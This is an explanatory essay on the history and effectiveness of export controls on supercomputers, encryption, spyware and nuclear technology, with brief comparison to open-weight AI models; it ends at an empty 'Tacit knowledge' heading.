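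The limit of 2,000 for military buyers failed the test from its first day because it was less than half the lower speed. GAO found that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen it. Even so, a low limit for weapons laboratories has some value because it stops manufacturers from knowingly selling computers to them and providing maintenance. The laboratories have to buy through a middleman and do without support, which makes the computers more expensive to get and run, but they can still get them.

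### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limits applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around them by linking several permitted computers into a cluster. Software divides a problem into parts, sends each part to a different machine and combines the results. The machines can be ordinary workstations or personal computers, the network is a standard product, and some of the software is free on the internet.

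In 1995 Goodman and colleagues accepted that nobody could control clusters but decided against basing the export limit on them. The links between clustered machines were ten to a hundred times worse, in both capacity and delay, than those inside a purpose-built parallel computer. This hardly matters when the parts of a problem are independent, as in analysing a large batch of images. But in a weather forecast, conditions in one region affect the next, so the processors must keep exchanging results, and in a cluster they spend much of their time waiting for those results to arrive. Studies of the time found that clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match more integrated machines on many problems, though not on weather prediction.

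Clusters improved quickly. In May 1999, a committee of industry and government experts advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. A civilian buyer in China still needed a licence for a single computer rated above 7,000. The government knew of the report when it raised the limit to 28,000 in August 2000. That December, GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

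The rating of 70,000 exaggerates what a cluster could do. According to the Livermore scientists, clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. They were also harder to run than to assemble, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. GAO noted that this was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. An Indian computing centre that the Commerce Department had already listed as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design. A limit on single machines could still have an effect on some tasks, those that could not be split up or that needed an answer too quickly for a cluster. Neither the president's report of August 2000 nor GAO identified these tasks.

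Raising the limit could not solve this problem. In January 2001 the government raised it to 85,000 MTOPS, above the fastest cluster in the committee's report, but a buyer could still exceed it by linking more machines or the faster ones that could now be exported. Some officials considered controlling the network equipment instead. GAO's experts thought this would be nearly impossible because the equipment was cheap and made in many countries.

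### Who had studied the security effects?

In 1998 and again in 2000, GAO reviewed the increases and found that the government had not properly examined what foreign militaries could do with the computers it was clearing for export.

GAO's first review criticised both the Stanford study and the officials who had used it. It objected that Goodman and colleagues had called machines uncontrollable without measuring how many got past the controls or what it would cost to track them. Their estimates of how many installed machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had also been asked to assess how countries of concern might use fast computers, but did not do so because the government had too little data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 increase in the limits because, a former official said, nobody had assigned it one.

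The Energy Department did not complete a study of nuclear uses until June 1998, two and a half years after the increase. It concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because both had just gathered data from test explosions. A personal computer was enough for the simple weapons that a new nuclear state would be building. By the time of the study, American firms had sold China at least 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS without individual licences. The Commerce Department granted 42 licences for such computers in fiscal year 1997, for all countries combined, down from 395 in 1995.

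The Commerce Department answered that computers were changing too fast and were too widely available to control, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's arms industry. It added that many military tasks ran well on machines that nobody could control. GAO asked for the research behind this last claim and received nothing beyond the Stanford study. It also pointed out that the Defense Department's own list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important for developing weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department replied that officials had considered the threat in 1995, but GAO disputed this.

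The 1997 law required the president to explain the military significance of each increase, but the explanations remained incomplete. In 1998, the Defense and Commerce departments had sponsored another study that identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found only 22 applications in the president's report of August 2000. The agency responsible for that part of the report told GAO that it lacked the resources to do its own study. GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for better ways to control computing, and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures it needed against other countries' military gains.

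Commerce and Defense largely agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS but rejected both recommendations. They said they were already reviewing the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of a review that covered it. Commerce thought the best countermeasure was to keep American forces supplied with good computers. Defense said examples of military uses were enough, because so many military activities benefited from computing, often on almost any machine.

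Computer firms argued that foreign sales paid for the next generation of American machines, and that licensing would shift those sales to foreign rivals, who would invest the profits and catch up. McLoughlin and Fergusson doubt that much money was at stake in China, which in 2004 bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of the total exported. The controls may have kept that figure down, but GAO had found little foreign competition in 1998, which also weakens the industry's case. The industry's stronger argument was the one about the Lego set, because easy upgrades undermined the limits even if no foreign firm made a comparable machine.

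Goodman and colleagues were largely right about controllability, despite their thin evidence, and by 2000 GAO was itself describing computing power that export controls could not contain. But GAO's complaint about the missing threat assessments is still valid. Officials could not have enforced a lower limit, so a better assessment might not have justified one, but the armed forces could have learned from it what to prepare for.

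Keeping an outdated limit also added to the government's inspection work. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 checks on delivered computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need a licence. The checks showed little, because inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be but not what it was calculating.

In January 2001, in the last days of his presidency, Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on fast computers because there was no meaningful standard for them. He kept them because the 1997 law required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

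### Why the measure changed in 2006

MTOPS was a single rating calculated from a computer's hardware. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out other factors, such as how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In December 1997 experts from government, industry and universities found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Supporters replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, and MTOPS stayed in use for another eight years.

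When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS, it explained that the measure could not distinguish commodity machines, built from cheap processors on general sale, from specialised ones such as vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which suits many scientific problems. Vector computers had greater military value, but MTOPS understated their performance relative to large groups of ordinary processors. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips had come to do very quickly for sound and pictures, and this could overstate a commodity machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. A limit high enough to free ordinary servers would therefore also free some of the specialised computers that officials most wanted to control.

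The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on long decimal numbers (64 bits or more), the kind used in scientific work. It is the computer's peak rate in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The bureau based these weights on performance tests of both kinds of machine, and called the 0.3 a rough approximation. Wassenaar members agreed on the formula in December 2005, and the United States applied it from April 2006, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops for tier 3. An exporter could therefore sell a non-vector machine with a peak of up to 2.5 teraflops without a licence (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), but a vector machine only up to about 0.83.

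The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters were already on the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so a lower limit would have restricted only computing power that China already had. This reasoning matches the lower half of the Stanford test. The machines still under control were also easier to track. Industry experts had told GAO in 2000 that the world market for specialised supercomputers was around 300 a year, few enough for manufacturers to know where each one was.

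Critics quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson had warned that a limit in teraflops would only replace one measure of relative speed with another. The new formula partly addressed that objection, because its weights separated two kinds of computer that MTOPS had not distinguished. But the limit was still a fixed speed, so a commodity machine that fell under it in 2006 would have faster successors that exceeded it.

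## Did export controls stop the spread of encryption and hacking software?

The limits on computers applied to objects that a customs officer could inspect, but software crosses borders unseen over a network, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Its author can also publish the source code, the text that programmers write, and in the United States the constitutional protection of free speech then applies. The American government still tried for decades to control encryption. From 2013, governments also tried to control the hacking software that private firms sell to police forces and intelligence agencies.

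### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its buyers were governments, and the United States classed it as a munition, alongside weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the State Department had to approve each sale to each customer, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Approval took weeks or months, and firms that sold through dealers often did not know who the customer was. The department could also refuse a sale even if the customer could buy a comparable product from another country.

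In the 1970s encryption became a subject of public research. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA tried to restrain this research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter. The NSA also hoped that a committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency.

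Export law gave the government more influence over products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and it had to design encryption into a product from the start. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. So many firms sold the weak version to Americans too.

Officials first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by its strength, but banks need encryption as strong as the military's. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software firm RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products that used either of two ciphers from the firm with keys of at most 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month.

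### PGP and the Bernstein case

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released a free email-encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in California investigated him for more than a year before the case was dropped without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Diffie and Landau suspect the case was dropped because of the book, since a prosecutor would have had to argue that mailing a program abroad was a crime while selling the same text in a shop was legal. Whatever the reason, a conviction could not have recalled the copies already abroad.

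The government continued to claim that source code needed a licence in electronic form but not on paper. Most researchers ignored this requirement, but Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish a new cipher online, challenged it in court as a restraint on free speech. He won in the district court and again in the court of appeals in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules and persuaded the court to declare the dispute moot. American courts therefore never settled whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

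### Why a 40-bit limit could not last

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one needs 2^(*n*−1) attempts on average, so each added bit doubles the search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many.

Faster computers reduce the protection a key provides. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, so a key loses one bit of effective strength in that time, or about 14 bits in 20 years. They advised at least 75 bits for data needing protection in 1996, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. At the same rate, a 40-bit key that took a personal computer a month to break in 1992 would have taken less than a day by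 2000.

Public contests confirmed the trend. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results, some of which appear below.

| Contest began | Key | Who searched | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40-bit | One of two teams that succeeded independently | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 people | 32 hours |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | A Berkeley student using idle university machines | 3.5 hours |
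| January 1997 | 48-bit | A group with up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days |
| January 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | Volunteers with up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
| January 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | Volunteers over the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit (DES) | The same machine, with volunteers | 22 hours |

The Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he tested 100 billion keys an hour on about 250 machines. He found the 40-bit key somewhat faster than average, since a search at that speed would typically take about five and a half hours. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines about 41 years on average.

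The purpose-built machine came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that wanted to refute official claims that breaking DES took months on multimillion-dollar networks. It cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. This search was lucky too, finding the key after testing a quarter of the possible keys. The average search would have taken nearly five days. Putting the design on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules, so EFF published it only in a printed book, which readers anywhere in the world could order.

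Blaze and colleagues had forecast that custom chips costing $300,000 would find a DES key in three hours on average. EFF's machine, built two years later for slightly less, was more than thirty times slower than forecast. Clayton considers the Blaze group's estimates for programmable chips optimistic too, but notes that the error changes the key length needed by only a couple of bits. Even a thirtyfold error changes it by only about five bits, so a 40-bit key would still have offered little protection against anyone with $10,000 to spend.

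Anyone free to choose the key length can easily stay ahead of code-breaking machines. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, yet EFF's machine would have needed about 60 billion billion years to find the longer key. Programmers could exceed the key limit almost at once, while computer makers had to develop a faster machine before they could exceed an export limit. As the key limit became outdated, it therefore did the most harm to customers whose suppliers obeyed it.

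### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

The Clinton administration first tried to replace the limit on key length with guaranteed government access. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system in which government agencies would hold copies of the keys, but hardly anyone adopted it. In 1996 the National Academies panel, whose members included many former officials, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and that products using DES should be easy to export.

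Later that year the government moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, although many of the same officials moved with them. It also offered firms two years of fairly free DES exports if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the government relaxed the limit to 56 bits before the two years were up, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

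The United States also tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls through Wassenaar, the looser successor to CoCom. In December 1998 the members agreed to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, implying that they would control anything stronger. But each member decides its own licences, and European governments grew suspicious of American motives after reports that a US-led network was intercepting commercial communications. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), this effectively ended the old regime, and the United States adopted similar terms a month later.

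By that time, the US government had dropped the key-length limit. In 1999, after a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. From 14 January 2000, a firm could export almost any retail encryption product after a single government review, meant to take no more than 30 days. Developers of open-source programs, which anyone may read and change, only had to notify the government when they posted their code. Stricter rules remained for sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects national communications networks, the main target of American eavesdropping.

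### How long did the controls delay encryption?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the usual verdict that the controls failed, because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost. But Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the fifty-year policy "succeeded for forty of those years." The two verdicts apply to different aims. By 1991 at the latest, anyone determined to use strong encryption could do so, and a survey in December 1997 found DES in 281 foreign products. If the aim was to deny encryption to hostile governments and careful criminals, the controls had failed by then.

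The NSA also gained from keeping encryption rare. It has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record an intercepted message, and when few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out as interesting. But if many people encrypt, even weakly, the agency can no longer pick out the messages it wants, and its disks fill up. Some enthusiasts' use of PGP therefore mattered much less than strong encryption built into every office program, and the export controls had a real effect on the latter.

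Forty years overstates the delay, though. There was hardly any civilian demand for encryption before the 1970s, so the delay cannot have begun much before 1977 and lasted at most 23 years, until the liberalisation of 2000. For software used on the internet, demand became strong only in the mid-1990s, so a delay of about five years is more plausible. Even some of that may have had other causes. Diffie and Landau mention the cost of building encryption into communication systems and the small benefit to a user until most others have it too. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in blaming the export rules, but they also credit the rules with a success that most critics deny.

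The export rules also weakened web security long after they ended. To comply with them, programmers had built weak "export" modes into the protocols that protect web traffic, and many servers still accepted those modes years later. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone placed between a browser and a website tricks both into using an export mode with a 512-bit public key. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table because attackers have shortcuts for breaking them.) In 1999 a team needed more than seven months, nearly 300 machines and a Cray supercomputer to break one such key. By 2015 it took about seven hours of rented computing and cost about $100, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015). The paper estimates that about 12% of popular websites were vulnerable, and the NSA's public site was one of them.

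Researchers found two more attacks on leftover export modes within a year. The second, disclosed in March 2016, exploited 40-bit keys, and about a third of servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable to some form of it. An attacker could use it to read some connections for about $440 in computing costs, even when the user's browser was up to date. The controls had made eavesdropping easier for several years, and the resulting weaknesses still exposed users sixteen years after the government abandoned the limit.

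### The 2013 control on intrusion software

By the early 2010s, researchers were finding commercial spyware on the devices of dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members responded by adding controls related to "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined this as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products used to create, deliver and operate it, such as the console police use to direct spyware. They did not control the intrusion software itself, partly because a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would then have been exporting it.

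The last item alarmed security researchers. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of attack code to prove the flaw is real, then explains to the manufacturer, possibly in another country, how the code works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 that would have required licences for every destination except Canada. A security firm might have needed one just to discuss a flaw with a foreign employee. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* describes an active tradition of campaigning by security professionals, lawyers and open-source advocates that came out of the encryption dispute, and such groups were prominent among the objectors. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal.

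In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the control on software for operating intrusion tools to products for command and control, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States did not bring its version into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites Wassenaar's treatment of encryption and network security tools as a warning about poor regulation. The criticism fits the 2013 text well, but the 2017 revision removed much of the burden on researchers and still covered the spyware trade.

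Governments could still grant licences under the revised wording. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the Wassenaar list through its own law, so NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone spyware, needed export licences. The Israeli defence ministry approved sales to governments that went on to spy on journalists and opposition politicians. Italy and Greece, which are members, also licensed spyware exports. Italy gave the spyware firm Hacking Team a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed the firm's customers. Greece licensed exports of the Predator spyware sold by Intellexa, a group whose Israeli founder had moved his business to Greece from Cyprus after the Cypriot police began investigating it.

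### FinFisher

FinFisher made spyware called FinSpy and was first linked to a British company, Gamma. In 2012, before Wassenaar had a rule on spyware, the British government told Gamma that FinSpy needed an export licence because it contained controlled encryption. The business later operated from Munich. The European Union applied the new Wassenaar control on spyware from the end of 2014, and the German government said it had granted no licences for such software after that.

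In 2017 FinFisher's spyware, FinSpy, turned up on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Four German organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the firm's premises and its managers' homes in 2020. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 after prosecutors moved to seize its accounts. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a 2015 contract worth about €5 million. They alleged that the group had used companies abroad to conceal the seller.

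The export control helped to shut down FinFisher, which had sold spyware for about a decade, whereas no prosecution had shut down PGP. But the Turkish service had already received the product, the investigation began four years after the contract, and other vendors kept selling to similar customers. FinFisher's closure probably reduced the supply of spyware for a time without preventing any government willing to pay from buying it.

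### Published code and serviced products

Prosecutors in Munich had more leverage because FinFisher's customers depended on their vendor. Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers need a steady supply of newly found flaws, along with training and technical support. Without a vendor, a copy of the spyware soon loses much of its value. A court can also try the vendor's managers and freeze its bank accounts. PGP needed no vendor, since anyone with the source code could compile it, change it and pass it on, and a long enough key would protect messages for decades.

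Even spyware sold under licence can spread freely once its code leaks. When an intruder published Hacking Team's files in 2015, criminals began using the attack code in them within days, and revoking the firm's export licence the next year had no effect on those copies. The American encryption rules of 2000 had already drawn a similar distinction. They removed most controls on published source code and retail software, but still required licences for specialised equipment and for sales to governments, where a company knows its customer.

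Open-weight AI models are the ones most like PGP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that they "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because anyone can distribute the files instantly, and that governments should therefore concentrate on hardware. The comparison fits copying better than use, because any personal computer can run PGP while the largest models need expensive chips. A closed model is more like a serviced product, unless someone steals or publishes its weights.

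## Why did nuclear and missile controls last longer?

Enriched uranium cannot be copied the way encryption software can. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The weapons have spread slowly, and governments have worked for decades to keep it that way. Their first method, secrecy, preserved the American monopoly for only four years.

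### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. Most American experts had expected the Soviets to take longer. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found forecasts ranging from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, raised his estimate from about ten years in September 1945 to 15 or 20 in November. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, which was much closer but still too long.

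Gordin says that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew, for example, that an organisation he controlled had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium. CIA analysts also relied on the Soviet shortage of ore. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and in July 1948 they called mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that date five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr's collection of declassified documents (2009), they repeated it again three weeks after the test, just before President Truman announced the test.

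The analysts had evidence that the Soviet uranium shortage was less severe than they thought. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on this scale except to make uranium metal, and the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

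Gordin still thinks the lack of ore significantly hampered the Soviet project, so the uranium monopoly probably caused some delay. It also made American officials too confident about how much time they had.

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project shortened the American monopoly. Burr, following the historian David Holloway, estimates that they saved the Soviets a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years. Without espionage, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. In 1948, as War on the Rocks recounts, Groves wrote that even complete blueprints would not give the Soviets a bomb within a decade. Industrialists had told him how hard it would be to copy the huge American uranium enrichment plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which did not require one. Groves also underestimated how much Stalin would take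 from a ruined civilian economy to pay for the bomb. The Soviets had already learned the most useful fact, that a bomb could work, from Hiroshima.

### Why forecasts of wide proliferation ran high

Forecasters expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did, and later overestimated how many other countries would build one. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence and independent experts. The table compares some of them with what happened. The wording of President Kennedy's forecast follows *Nuclear Phobia*, because Yusuf mistakenly counts the 15 to 25 countries in it as new nuclear states.

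| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1960, National Planning Association: 12 countries could make plutonium weapons within five years | Three of the 12 ever built a bomb (France, China and India) |
| February 1963, Defense Secretary McNamara: at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade | China and Israel did. India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built a few bombs and dismantled them |
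| March 1963, President Kennedy: a world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s | Six or seven in the mid-1970s, depending on whether India's test counts |
| 1966, Leonard Beaton: as many as 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | Eight states with their own weapons in 1995 |
| 1975, CIA: ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives | Pakistan and South Africa did |

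Forecasters were better at identifying countries that might build a bomb than at predicting what those countries would do. Every country that eventually built one had earlier been listed as a candidate. Yusuf attributes many early errors to treating technical ability as intent. The National Planning Association, for instance, ranked countries by industry and technology. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey argued that every country able to make a bomb had gone on to make one. Two years later, Beaton and his co-author John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to make one since 1957, but Canada did not want one.

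Politics also affected the estimates. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American intelligence on 16 countries and found that it had overestimated nine of them. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery thought existing policy often distorted the analysis. He cited North Korea, where warnings about a uranium programme grew more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s. But North Korea had a centrifuge plant by 2010, which weakens his example.

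Some of the forecasts may have helped prevent what they predicted. McNamara's memorandum compared the spread of weapons with and without a test ban, and this kind of alarm led governments to negotiate controls. A forecast of 25 nuclear powers might have been reasonable for a world without those controls, so its failure doesn't prove the danger was imaginary.

### How the controls work

The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the type needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains that a power reactor usually needs fuel with 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Raising the share is called enrichment. The alternative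 is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, so a country must make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from the used fuel. Either way, a government that knows how a bomb works still needs an industrial plant to make the material. The controls therefore concentrate on the material and the plants that make it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the countries that mattered most stayed out at first, including France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the early treaty to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier."

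Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's declared uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. They measure the stocks, compare them with the operator's records, and install seals and cameras. A government that diverts material from a declared plant risks discovery before it has enough for a bomb. Inspections work less well for hidden plants. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that choose to sign it.

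India exposed a different gap in 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published a list of nuclear items they would export only if the buyer accepted inspections. After the discoveries in Iraq, they added dual-use goods in 1992 and agreed to require inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including those built without foreign help. Like CoCom, the group is not based on a treaty, and its members can make exceptions, as they did for India in 2008.

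Alliances reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. American intelligence judged in 1960 that European countries able to build them would refrain as long as they believed in American protection. In the 1970s the United States could press South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work because both depended on it for their defence. States have sometimes used force against nuclear programmes in countries without such ties. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

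Counting cases cannot settle how much each of these measures contributed. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) reviewed the statistical research and found that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes were ambiguous, and that scholars rarely checked whether other plausible dates would change their results. The studies also left out influences such as prestige, and often measured the treaty and its institutions poorly. Individual countries are more informative. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, so refusing to sell them equipment could not have stopped them for long. American protection better explains their restraint. Supply controls are more likely to have mattered for countries that wanted a bomb but lacked the industry to build one.

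### Kemp's case against supply controls

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, denies that supply controls can stop even most of those countries. He bases his argument in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder in which the heavier type of uranium drifts outwards, leaving enriched gas nearer the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many of them in turn.

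Early American enrichment plants used an older method that consumed nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. According to a passage from Kemp's article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), the plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Such a plant is also very hard to detect.

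The basic centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved. Machine tools that were rare in the 1950s became common, and more information became public. Kemp concludes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly all states can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny them. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them, including Sweden and Italy, never built a bomb. He attributes their restraint to trade, alliances, the absence of serious threats and a widespread belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons.

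In 1960, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that secrecy could hold back only the latest advances in centrifuges. They also recommended safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade.

Kemp concedes that some governments, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's, cannot run a research programme, and that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. This matters because other countries particularly want to stop badly organised governments from getting a bomb. Sweden and Italy also had strong engineering industries, so their success with centrifuges is weak evidence of what a poorer country could do alone.

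### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan is a better test, since it was determined to have a bomb and had little industry. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, went home in the 1970s with centrifuge designs and parts stolen from his employers, and with lists of the firms that made the components. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) compares export controls to a filter that catches only the items on the export control list. Khan got around the controls by buying special steel parts, magnets and electrical equipment separately, which his engineers put together in Pakistan.

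One of A.Q. Khan's Dutch suppliers claimed to have worked with perhaps a thousand European companies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the early 1980s, China also gave Pakistan a tested bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for at least two bombs, the Washington Institute reports. Even so, Pakistan needed most of a decade to enrich uranium to bomb grade in its own plant. It tested its first weapons in 1998.

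The controls failed to stop Pakistan, as Kemp would expect, but it did not build its centrifuges from modest local means. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges without help and concentrated on buying abroad. But a government may import parts it could eventually make itself, because importing is quicker. According to Quartz, North Korea abruptly stopped importing centrifuge parts after 2003, yet it had a plant by 2010. That suggests a country can begin with foreign parts and later do without them.

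Better controls might have delayed Pakistan longer. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a report quoted in the Bulletin, blames weak export controls and Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that somebody else would make the sale if they did not. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no list of dual-use goods until 1992, long after Khan had bought what he needed. His success is therefore stronger evidence against the loose controls of the 1970s and 1980s than against strict ones.

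Khan then became a supplier, and his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. One of his associates offered designs to South Africa in 1989, but its government thought the price was too high, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The suppliers' group had assumed that few countries could sell the technology and that those countries would cooperate. Khan's network undermined that assumption before it was broken up in 2003 and 2004.

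Libya achieved the least of the buyers, although it bought the most. Besides centrifuges, it received plans for a warhead, with hundreds of pages of engineering drawings and handwritten notes. In *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (Los Angeles Times, 2005), two Western weapons specialists called the plans an excellent starting point for anyone developing a warhead. Libya never had a working enrichment plant, and gave up its programme in December 2003. Montgomery finds that such failures are common, and that countries such as Libya and Iraq failed despite a lot of foreign help, partly because secret suppliers sold them poor parts.

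### Tacit knowledge

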